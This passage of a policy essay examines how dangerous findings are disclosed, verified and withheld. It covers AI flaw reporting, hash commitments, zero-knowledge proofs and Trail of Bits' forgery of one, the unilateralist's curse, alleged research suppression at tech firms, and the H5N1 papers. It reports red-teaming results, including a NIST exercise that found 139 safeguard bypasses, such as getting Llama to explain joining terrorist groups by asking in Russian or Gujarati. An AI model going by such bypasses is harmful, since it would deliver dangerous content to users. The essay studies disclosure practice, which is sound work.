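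Developers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, found that 45 per cent of the companies did not mention flaws in AI. Anthropic has pointed out that there is no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and has published a draft scale. Until developers agree on one, they can't easily adopt severity-based deadlines for AI models like those Anthropic has set for software.

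One flaw may also affect several companies' models. Ines's strings work on two chatbots, so if she warned only one developer and then published, anyone could use them against the other. She would also have to consider the shops and clinics that build services on those chatbots. Software has a similar problem, which Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, called the upstream patch gap. The supplier of a component has a fix, but the companies that use the component have not yet passed it on to their customers. With AI, a researcher who finds a flaw in a shop's chatbot may also have no way to discover who made the model, and there may be nobody at the shop to tell. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 48 per cent of companies that provide models had a disclosure programme for AI flaws, compared with 17 per cent of other AI companies.

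AI developers recognised early that they would need to share such reports. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a way for developers to tell one another about serious risks and how to reduce them. In 2025 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues proposed a broader system for general-purpose AI, with standard reports of flaws, legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and a centre to pass each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how such a centre could work. It would label each report so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

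The following year, many researchers still didn't know where to send a report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI*. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Several times, researchers had asked the team where to report a flaw that affected more than one developer. Often they had to fill in several different forms. Some people posted jailbreaks on social media instead, which amounts to full disclosure without warning.

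Longpre and colleagues then built a free tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one set of answers into a standard report and can send it to several developers and public databases. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and developed the tool with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and bodies that already coordinate the handling of software flaws. Some organisations have committed to receiving its reports. The tool puts part of the 2025 proposal into practice, but it can't give researchers legal protection or make developers respond. According to the team's own comparison, nine of the 12 existing systems offer a route to public disclosure, but FLARE-AI does not, so someone still has to decide when to inform the public.

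Warning every affected developer also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a report within ninety days, a report to one developer has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, while a report to 20 has a chance of

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

Google Project Zero normally won't share its reports with anyone except whoever must write the fix, partly because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Limiting reports this way is harder with a flaw in AI models when every developer has to make its own fix. Ines could tell the two developers whose chatbots failed her test and give others only a general warning, but a developer whose chatbot she hadn't tested would then have to find out for itself whether her strings worked.

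Governments have also begun to require reports, but mostly of incidents. Longpre and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example, and define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A flaw that nobody has exploited is not an incident, so a developer that learned of Ines's strings in time to prevent harm might never have to report them.

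## How a withheld finding can still be checked

If Ines sends other developers only a general warning, they have to take her word that her strings work. She could be mistaken or exaggerating, and they can't test the strings themselves, as they normally would. Some techniques let outsiders check part of a finding without seeing it. None removes the need for trust entirely, so it matters what each one establishes.

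### Hash commitments

Ines could publish a hash of her full report today, as Anthropic did for its unpatched flaws, and release the report in ninety days. The hash is a short string that a standard program computes from the document. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, so readers could tell if she had altered the report before releasing it. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from a good hash, or to write a second document with the same hash. A hash would also have let the physicists of 1940 secure credit for being first without showing their papers to a journal.

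Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes in April 2026, when they announced the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Each hash corresponds to a file containing either a working attack or a report on a flaw. The targets included web browsers, cryptography libraries and a smartphone's lock screen. They acknowledged in a footnote that a hash doesn't prove what a file contains, and that the files could be empty. Once the files were published, readers could confirm that Anthropic had them in April, but until then they had to trust its description of them.

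A company could also cheat by hashing one report that says its model can break into banks and another that says it can't, then revealing only the one that turns out to be right. Readers can catch this only by counting the hashes and asking what happened to each report. An author can also give the secret away by hashing text that is easy to guess. If Ines hashed a single sentence naming the weak chatbot, a thief could hash the same sentence with each chatbot's name in turn until one matched. She can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before she hashes it.

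Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of hashes, which makes its findings easier to count. On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries, covering findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. Its policy is never to remove a hash. Once the disclosure period for a flaw ends, readers can download the underlying document and check it against the ledger. According to Anthropic, the document gives the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings available when the company computed the hash. This means nobody can quietly raise a rating afterwards.

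Readers of the ledger still have to trust Anthropic on some points. The ledger's dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so an outsider can rely only on the day someone else first saw the entry. Anthropic can also withdraw a finding before revealing it, in which case readers never learn what the hash stood for. Two hashes may also stand for the same flaw. In November Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws, mainly because many had turned out to be duplicates.

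An author can be held to account through a hash only if the author publishes the document behind it on time and somebody checks. In April, Anthropic promised to publish the document behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the matching flaw. On 17 July the page by Carlini and colleagues still showed all 15 hashes, including one for a cryptography flaw that had become public on the day of the announcement. They did not say when they had reported each flaw, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any document was overdue. For any flaw reported by 7 April, when the page appeared, the limit ran out on 20 August at the latest. The November dashboard doesn't mention the April hashes, and it uses a longer type of hash, so readers can't match the two sets.

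### Outside evaluators

Even an opened hash shows only what Anthropic wrote, not whether the flaw is real. An outside evaluator can test that while the details are still secret. The security firms that check Anthropic's findings reject false alarms and rate how serious the real flaws are. Anthropic reports that the firms' ratings matched Claude's exactly on 88 per cent of 1,868 findings. But the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings, or 56 per cent, and put most of the others one level lower. Anthropic says this is because projects often have their own rules for rating flaws, which the firms take into account and Claude can't see.

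Readers who accept these figures are trusting the firms instead of the model's maker. That is an improvement, but Anthropic chose and hired the firms and published the results, and a firm that hopes for more work may hesitate to report bad news. These firms did at least reject nearly half of the model's critical ratings, so they weren't simply approving whatever they received.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos Preview. An evaluator with access to the model can choose its own targets and measure how well the model attacks them, without seeing any of the flaws on Anthropic's list. Such a test could confirm that the model is dangerous, but not that a particular hidden report is correct. A government evaluator doesn't need the company's money, but it needs the company's permission to use an unreleased model, and the public has to trust it to publish unwelcome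 results.

Human evaluators can notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. If Ines shows her strings to Omar, who works at another laboratory, he may see that some of the "forbidden" answers her program counted are nonsense. But he could also leak the strings.

### Proof without an evaluator

A zero-knowledge proof lets people check a claim without learning the secret behind it. Suppose Ines has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Omar, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. Ines then looks and says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 right answers, Omar can be almost sure that the balls differ, but he still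 doesn't know which is red.

Google's quantum computing team used a much more elaborate proof in March 2026 to support a claim about breaking codes. Bitcoin and many other systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. The owner of a bitcoin has a secret number k, and the matching public key is a point on a curve,

Q = kG

which is the result of adding together k copies of a fixed point G, using a special rule for adding points. A computer can get from k to Q almost instantly. When k is 256 bits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer get back from Q to k in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could do it with a procedure called Shor's algorithm, and its owner could then spend other people's coins. Nobody has built one yet.

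In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum attack on these currencies would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is an error-protected unit of quantum memory made from hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are basic operations whose number largely determines how long the attack takes. On a scaled-up version of existing hardware, the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. A machine that had done half the work in advance could find a secret key about nine minutes after its owner revealed the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes steal the money before the payment was recorded.

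The team published these resource estimates but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations. Its reasoning resembles the case for publishing measurements of AI systems while keeping methods secret. An attacker could use the circuits, and cryptocurrencies will need a long time to move to cryptography that resists quantum computers. But if people overestimate the resources an attack requires, they will think they can safely delay the move.

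Babbush and colleagues point out that a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can break it may itself work as an attack. An estimate without evidence would therefore not have been enough. Google said in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) that it had engaged with the U.S. government about how to share the research, and it urged other teams to use zero-knowledge proofs too.

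### What Google proved

The proof covers only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on Bitcoin's curve. For the version with fewer qubits, Google proved that it has a circuit that adds points correctly on 9,024 test inputs and uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 17 million operations in total.

Readers can work out the cost of the whole attack from a formula in the paper. The attack repeats the addition 28 times, and each repetition also needs 3 × 2¹⁶ gates to look up values in a table:

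28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million

This is well below the 90 million that Google claimed. The estimates of nine minutes and 500,000 physical qubits also depend on hardware assumptions that the proof doesn't test, such as one error in every 1,000 operations and a control system that reacts in ten microseconds.

Omar could choose at random when to swap the balls, but Google had nobody to choose its test inputs, so the team wrote a program that derives them from the circuit itself. The program feeds the secret circuit into a function whose output looks random, and uses that output to generate 9,024 inputs. Any change to the circuit changes the inputs, so the team couldn't pick easy inputs first and then build a circuit to suit them. The program then simulates the circuit on each input, counts the gates, and stops if an answer is wrong or the circuit exceeds its limits. Google ran it inside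 a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that produces a proof that a program finished successfully without revealing the secret data it used.

If a circuit gives the wrong answer on a fraction e of all possible inputs, the probability that it passes every test is

(1 − e)⁹⁰²⁴

This probability is about 2⁻¹³⁰, or effectively zero, when e is 1 per cent, and about one in 8,300 when e is 0.1 per cent.

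The figure of one in 8,300 holds only if the inputs behave like independent random choices and the designer has only one try. But a dishonest designer could add two operations that cancel each other out, which would leave the circuit's answers unchanged but produce 9,024 new inputs. By repeating such changes, she could expect to find a version that passed after about 8,300 tries. With a 1 per cent error rate, she would need around 2¹³⁰ tries, far more than any computer could make. The paper's appendix therefore claims only that the circuit is right on at least 99 per cent of inputs, and even that claim depends on the function's output being as unpredictable as it looks.

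Google didn't need to prove more, because Shor's algorithm usually still works when a small share of the additions go wrong. Babbush and colleagues also note that the last stage of their proof system relies on elliptic curves, so anyone with the kind of quantum computer they warn about could forge the proof.

### The forged proof

Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged such a proof with an ordinary computer. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes the forgery, which Google's verification software accepted as genuine. It appeared to show that the company had a circuit that could add points with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, but the circuit actually used almost six million of them.

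Trail of Bits exploited two mistakes in the program that tested the circuit. To save computing time, the program didn't check that the code number of each operation was valid. By using a particular invalid number, the company made the program carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also didn't check that a gate's two inputs and its output were different qubits. By using one qubit for all three, the company could reset it to zero, erasing what it held. The gates in a quantum circuit have to be reversible, so no quantum computer could have run this circuit.

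The cryptography correctly proved that the program had finished successfully, but the program didn't establish what Google thought it did. Until Google corrected the mistakes, an accepted proof was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a false claim could pass too. Trail of Bits said Google's scientific claims were unaffected. It concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

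The company found the mistakes only because Google had published its testing program with clear instructions. Google could keep the circuits secret, but the program that checked them needed outside scrutiny as much as any scientific result does.

### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June 2026 André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the Inria centre in Rennes, published circuits that needed similar resources to Google's, with slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Craig Gidney, a co-author of the Google paper who had found the improvement a year earlier, explained in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) how Schrottenloher had done it. The most resource-intensive part of adding two points is a multiplication, and the Google team had already published a way to multiply with less memory, in a paper about a different algorithm. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and combined the ideas.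 Gidney wrote that the team had known the clue was there and hadn't expected the secret to last the year.

The time until others found the result, T in the earlier model of secrecy's value, was therefore about two months. Those two months probably prevented no thefts, because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits. To prevent any, the secret would have had to last until someone built one. Gidney put the probability of that happening within years at between 10 and 50 per cent. The proof gave cryptocurrency developers a credible warning, but publishing the circuits would have done that too.

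Gidney concluded that "we should just publish openly," although the paper he had co-signed called it prudent to stop publishing the details of such attacks. Schrottenloher had a published clue to work from, so his success doesn't show how long a better-kept secret would last. Gidney gave three reasons to expect secrets like this to fail anyway.

### Do Gidney's reasons apply to AI?

Announcing a secret attracts people who want to uncover it. Quantum computing is such a small field that Gidney thought publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred, and the Google paper had already prompted a public competition to find better circuits for adding points. Publicity could have the same effect on a neglected problem, such as a flaw in an obscure program, but not on one that thousands of people already work on, such as how to train AI models more cheaply.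 A zero-knowledge proof is especially risky for a neglected problem because whoever publishes it has to state exactly what it proves, which shows readers where to look. A hash can be published without any description of its subject, and Anthropic leaves the affected project's name out of its ledger until the disclosure period is over.

People also find it easier to solve a problem once they know that a solution exists. Gidney mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. This is a serious difficulty for AI capability findings, as OpenAI's rush to solve the Millennium problems suggests. Hearsay prompted that rush, and a proof would have been more convincing. The difficulty is smaller for software flaws, because attackers already assume that every large program has some.

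Finally, someone who proves that they hold a dangerous secret also shows criminals and hostile governments whom to threaten. Gidney thought it would be idiotic to publish such a proof once quantum computers could use the secret. Large AI companies are already obvious targets, so proving that they hold one more finding would add little to their danger. Such a proof would increase the danger to Ines much more, since she works alone and few people have heard of her.

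Gidney's reasons would hold equally if Google had announced its result without any proof, so they count against announcing a secret in general, but not against complete silence. To justify open publication, he also needs the claim that defenders must know what resources an attack would require, which he believes. Where defenders could do nothing with the knowledge, as with centrifuge designs in the 1960s, the same reasons would favour saying nothing.

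### Which AI findings could be proved this way

A zero-knowledge proof works only for a claim that a computer program can check. This includes claims about many software flaws, since a program can test whether a secret input makes another program crash. Babbush and colleagues note that other researchers had proposed such proofs for software but seem to have tried them only on flaws that were already public. An AI company could also keep a mathematical proof secret and still prove that Lean accepts it, though readers wouldn't know whether an AI had written it.

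Ines would have a harder time proving that her strings work, because she would have to run the chatbot inside the virtual machine, and only its developer has the weights. Even the developer might find the proof impractical to produce. Google's proof covered a computation of several billion steps, while a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for every word or piece of a word it writes, and producing a proof takes far more work than running the computation. Someone would also have to write a program that decides whether an answer counts as forbidden, and a cheat could try to fool that program as Trail of Bits fooled Google's.

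The claims that matter most to the public are usually even less suitable. No program can run 9,024 tests and settle whether a model is safe to release, or whether an interpretability researcher has correctly explained why the model lies. A developer could prove that a model passed a fixed list of safety tests, but people would still have to judge whether they were the right tests. To judge that, they need evaluators who can use the model, ask their own questions and publish the answers even if the developer dislikes them.

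## Who decides, and for how long

Ines assumed that publishing her strings was her decision. But other teams may have found the same strings, and any of them can publish. Suppose ten teams have independently discovered a dangerous method, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each team thinks carefully and has only a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

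1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

and the other nine then kept quiet for nothing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic judgement decides, so the act happens too often.

This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is −1 and the errors are typically about 1 in size, each person has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent. As the group grows, the average estimate gets closer to the true value, but the highest estimate gets further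 above the true value. The winner of an auction often pays too much for the same reason.

The 65 per cent figure depends on the ten teams making their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed risk assessment, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone publishes would be closer to 10 per cent.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. The physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that fission releases extra neutrons and vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and told colleagues. Bostrom et al. say this triggered Britain's bomb project, though it can't have been the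 only cause, since Joliot's paper had already prompted official research there. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

### When anyone can block publication

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when every reviewer must approve a paper. If a harmless and useful paper has ten reviewers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the Norse myth of Baldr, who remained in the underworld because one giantess refused to weep for him when his release required everything in the world to do so. They also mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

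A field therefore can't avoid the curse by giving everyone a veto. A majority vote guards much better against both mistaken publication and mistaken withholding. If ten people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong is about one in 6,800.

But the ten teams may not know that the others exist, and a team that looks for them may have to reveal what it has found. Sharing evidence, the simplest remedy that Bostrom and colleagues consider, has the same difficulty. It also may not produce agreement, because people who have seen the same facts can still weigh them differently.

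Another remedy, which needs no communication, is for a team to ask before it publishes what it should believe if it turns out to be the only one in favour. Sensible bidders at an auction do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth. In one version of the model, four people do best if each publishes only when their estimate of the value of publishing is above 1, instead of above 0. If the true value is −1, this rule cuts the chance that somebody publishes from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If the true value is +1, the chance falls only from almost 100 per cent to 94 per cent.

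*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse mainly affects people who don't allow for it, though it is often thought to affect everyone who can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that fully rational people would avoid the curse, but doubt that real people can do the calculation, which requires estimating how many others could act and how unreliable everyone's judgement is. A rough version seems manageable, though. If Ines learns that nine other teams have had her strings for a year and said nothing, she should take their silence as evidence against publishing. It is much weaker evidence if she is only guessing that they have the strings.

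People can also keep their own opinion but let someone else decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, though it wouldn't correct that person's mistakes. More practically, people could follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or publish only if they expect that most of the others would agree.

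Existing customs may be too patchy to help. Bostrom and colleagues cite a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for dangerous information. However, *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a later survey in which only 7.7 per cent of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written policy on such papers. An author rejected by one journal could have tried another, so the most permissive editor would have decided whether the paper was published. National laws have the same weakness when scientists in several countries have the same result.

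Someone also has to choose who votes. The people able to publish are the easiest to identify, but they aren't a fair sample, because researchers who thought the work too dangerous may have abandoned it. The patients who rely on a chatbot would have no vote on whether to publish a way to break it, though they could be hurt either way. Bostrom and colleagues mention both problems but don't resolve them.

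Another objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked the papers presumably thought it would be wrong, so a vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this kind of objection, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. They reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones, and that scientists used to defer too much to authority, which offset the curse, whereas scientists today win prizes for being first.

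That reply is plausible but hard to test. Ellsberg's case also differs from that of the ten teams because his colleagues worked for the government whose failures the papers revealed. The argument for deferring to a group depends on its members judging the common good, so his colleagues' opposition was poor evidence that publication would harm the public.

### Public harm or private embarrassment

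If only one company has a finding, nobody else can publish it, so the unilateralist's curse is not a reason for the company to withhold it. The greater danger is that the company will withhold a finding that embarrasses it, either believing or pretending that publication would harm the public.

In 2020, scientists at Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure how people felt when they stopped using Facebook for a week. According to internal documents quoted in The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), these people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The documents come from a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other companies. The districts' lawyers allege that Meta stopped the research instead of publishing it, and later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed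 teenage girls. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawyers relied on cherry-picked quotations. In November 2025 the underlying documents were not public, so outsiders couldn't check either account.

According to the lawyers, Meta said internally that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results, while an employee insisted they were valid. Meta's explanation could be true, because the participants knew they had given up Facebook, and those who had read that it was bad for them may have expected to feel better. But Meta could have foreseen this problem before the study began. If it would have published a favourable result obtained the same way, then it objected to the finding itself. A company can avoid that suspicion by promising, before it sees any results, to publish them along with the study's weaknesses.

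The dispute at OpenAI concerns a whole team's work. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises reporting by Wired, his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Anonymous sources told Wired that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. It also employs outside economists part-time to lead their own projects.

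None of these accounts identifies a particular finding that OpenAI withheld, so they are better evidence that some researchers felt constrained than that the company suppressed results. Miles Brundage, who left in October 2024, similarly listed "more freedom to publish" among his reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, but still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work.

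OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for what happens. This expectation is a good reason to act on bad news, but not obviously a reason to withhold it. If AI is going to eliminate jobs, workers and governments need to know, whoever did the study. A company that published its estimates of time saved but not of jobs lost would mislead readers even if every published figure were right.

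Google DeepMind's reported motive is more openly commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers to keep competitors from benefiting from them. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

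A company can defend a six-month delay for a valuable method on commercial grounds, and the delay has an end. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports a more serious allegation from former scientists, who describe a reluctance to release studies that showed Google's Gemini model to be weaker than its rivals. Customers choosing between the models would want that information. Avoiding embarrassment can't be the only motive, though, because Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

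DeepMind's researchers reportedly need several approvals before they can publish, so any one approver can block a paper. If three managers each independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, they would block about 27 per cent of the papers that deserved publication. Strict rules may also drive researchers away. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The firm that compiled these figures suspects the publication rules contributed. But staff also blamed low morale, rivals' pay offers and frustration over Google's place in the AI race, so the figures can't show how much the rules mattered.

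Governments can also have an interest in withholding findings. In October 2024, researchers spent two days trying to break several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The exercise was linked to a programme run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. government agency. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, when they asked in Russian or Gujarati, they could get Meta's Llama model to explain how to join terrorist groups.

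A participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the researchers' report never appeared. The reason is less certain, but several people told Wired that NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

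The exercise itself did not stay secret. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) described its design at the following year's conference in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, though they called the agency only "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". NIST also kept publishing related work, including *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 report on a separate pilot in which testers tried, for example, to get a chatbot to reveal the endings of television programmes.

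Fear of attacks could have justified removing the 139 methods from the unpublished report, but not withholding the finding that some categories in NIST's own risk framework were too vague to use. If the anonymous accounts are right, officials may have stayed silent without being ordered to, because they expected their new superiors to object. The researchers would then have had no formal decision to challenge.

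### The bird flu papers

In 2011, by contrast, an outside board openly reviewed whether two papers should appear in full. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for people. The natural virus seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Some scientists thought the true death rate was lower, because doctors may never have seen the mild cases.

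Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. U.S. officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. The board could advise the journals but had no legal power over them (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

In December 2011 all 23 members of the board voted to recommend that the journals remove the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the danger that someone would make a weapon outweighed the benefits to science and public health, which included better vaccines and a way to monitor wild birds for dangerous mutations. The board worried less about accidents in laboratories that copied the work.

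The board still wanted researchers with a legitimate need to receive the details. *Science* agreed to omit them if the government produced a "written, transparent plan" for supplying them to every responsible scientist who asked. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified, including those in other countries, and then keep them from passing the details on. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing to take it on. Fouchier had also already announced the general result at an influenza conference.

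In February 2012, at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The U.S. government then asked its board to consider revised versions of both papers, which had more information about how the viruses spread. In March the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. Its members had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed, and Berns said they had also found that they couldn't make redaction work. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, so the board's advice had kept the details out of print for about half a year.

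A board should be able to change its mind when it receives new evidence, so the reversal does not show that the review failed. It is more worrying that the lack of a system for distributing the details to selected readers influenced the outcome. Without such a system, a board that wants only some readers to have the details must choose between telling everyone and telling nobody, so the system needs to be in place before a dangerous paper arrives.

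The authors and editors could hardly have done the job of the board, whose members had security clearances. Holtcamp describes an earlier paper about a mousepox virus that killed mice normally resistant to it. Someone might use the same technique to make smallpox more dangerous, but the paper's authors and editors could not see the classified information about who might have smallpox. The microbiologist Richard Ebright went further, saying that researchers who work on pathogens disregard the public interest when left to themselves. Ron Atlas, another microbiologist, thought mandatory controls would fail because the United States can classify only its own research. Fouchier's case partly supports both men, because his work needed outside review but he did it in the Netherlands.

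### Written rules

The simplest rule comes from NSDD-189, a directive that President Ronald Reagan issued in September 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires secrecy, the funding agency must classify the research. The government may not restrict unclassified results unless a statute requires it to. The directive distinguishes fundamental research from companies' proprietary research, so it offers little guidance on most of what AI companies discover in-house.

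Classification at least comes with an appeal and an end date. Under the U.S. classification order of December 2009, officials classifying information had to set a date or event for its release. The normal limit was ten years, or 25 for more sensitive information, with a few exceptions such as the key design concepts of nuclear weapons. People with authorised access could challenge a decision and appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders could request a review but had to know roughly what to ask for.

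After the bird flu dispute, the U.S. government tried to make its decisions earlier. Under a policy of March 2012, agencies looked for government-funded projects that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and might, for example, make them spread more easily. If the researchers couldn't produce an acceptable plan for the risks, the agency could withdraw the money, classify the research or ask them to leave details out of their papers. Under a 2013 framework for H5N1 research, an agency couldn't fund a project without approval from officials above it, partly because the agency might have a conflict of interest. The agency could still turn down a project those officials had approved.

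The 2013 framework also allowed funding only for research whose results the scientists expected to share widely. Officials would therefore not have to withhold a dangerous result, because they would not have funded work likely to produce one. Epstein points out that neither these policies nor their 2024 successor applied to privately funded research, and private companies pay for much of the work on AI.

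Screening every project need not be a great burden. Holtcamp cites a study in which a first reading of 3,444 progress reports on biomedical research flagged about 100 (2.9 per cent) as possibly dual use. A second study, using a stricter definition, flagged about 12 of 734 projects, and a closer look found that none could readily be used to harm the public. The share could be higher in AI, where a reader may need only a public chatbot to apply a finding.

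In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, published six recommendations on publishing AI research. It asked researchers to discuss possible harms in their papers, research leaders to consider those harms earlier, and conferences and journals to set up a separate review for risky papers. The recommendations are voluntary and leave the decision whether to publish with the authors, their employers and the conferences. They don't create a body to hear appeals or set a date when a withheld result must be published.

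More recent policies are clearer about when secrecy ends. The disclosure deadlines that Google and Anthropic set for software flaws expire whether or not the software's maker is ready, and DeepMind's reported embargo lasts six months. But DeepMind both decides what is sensitive and benefits from the delay, and its customers have no way to object. Navaie's public log would at least let them see what is being restricted.

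### Appeals and expiry

Whether an appeal helps depends on who can make one. Suppose a reviewer makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, an independent panel does the same, and authors always appeal when the reviewer refuses. A harmless paper then stays blocked only if both are wrong, which happens 1 per cent of the time. But a dangerous paper also gets a second chance. The reviewer wrongly approves 10 per cent of dangerous papers, and the panel wrongly approves a tenth of the other 90 per cent, so the total is

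0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 per cent

Allowing appeals only against decisions to withhold would suit a company's study of how often its chatbot misleads patients, because wrongly withholding such a study is usually worse than wrongly publishing it. For research such as a method of making a virus spread, people who fear publication should also be able to appeal. The panel would then settle every disputed case, so it would improve decisions only if it judged better than the reviewer did. For the same reason, its members shouldn't work for anyone the finding would embarrass.

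An end date matters because it requires anyone who wants to keep withholding findings to justify the delay. Without one, somebody must take responsibility for publishing, and can always play safe by waiting a little longer, as Condon advised with the wartime plutonium papers. If those papers had been due for release on a fixed date, officials would have had to give a reason to stop them.

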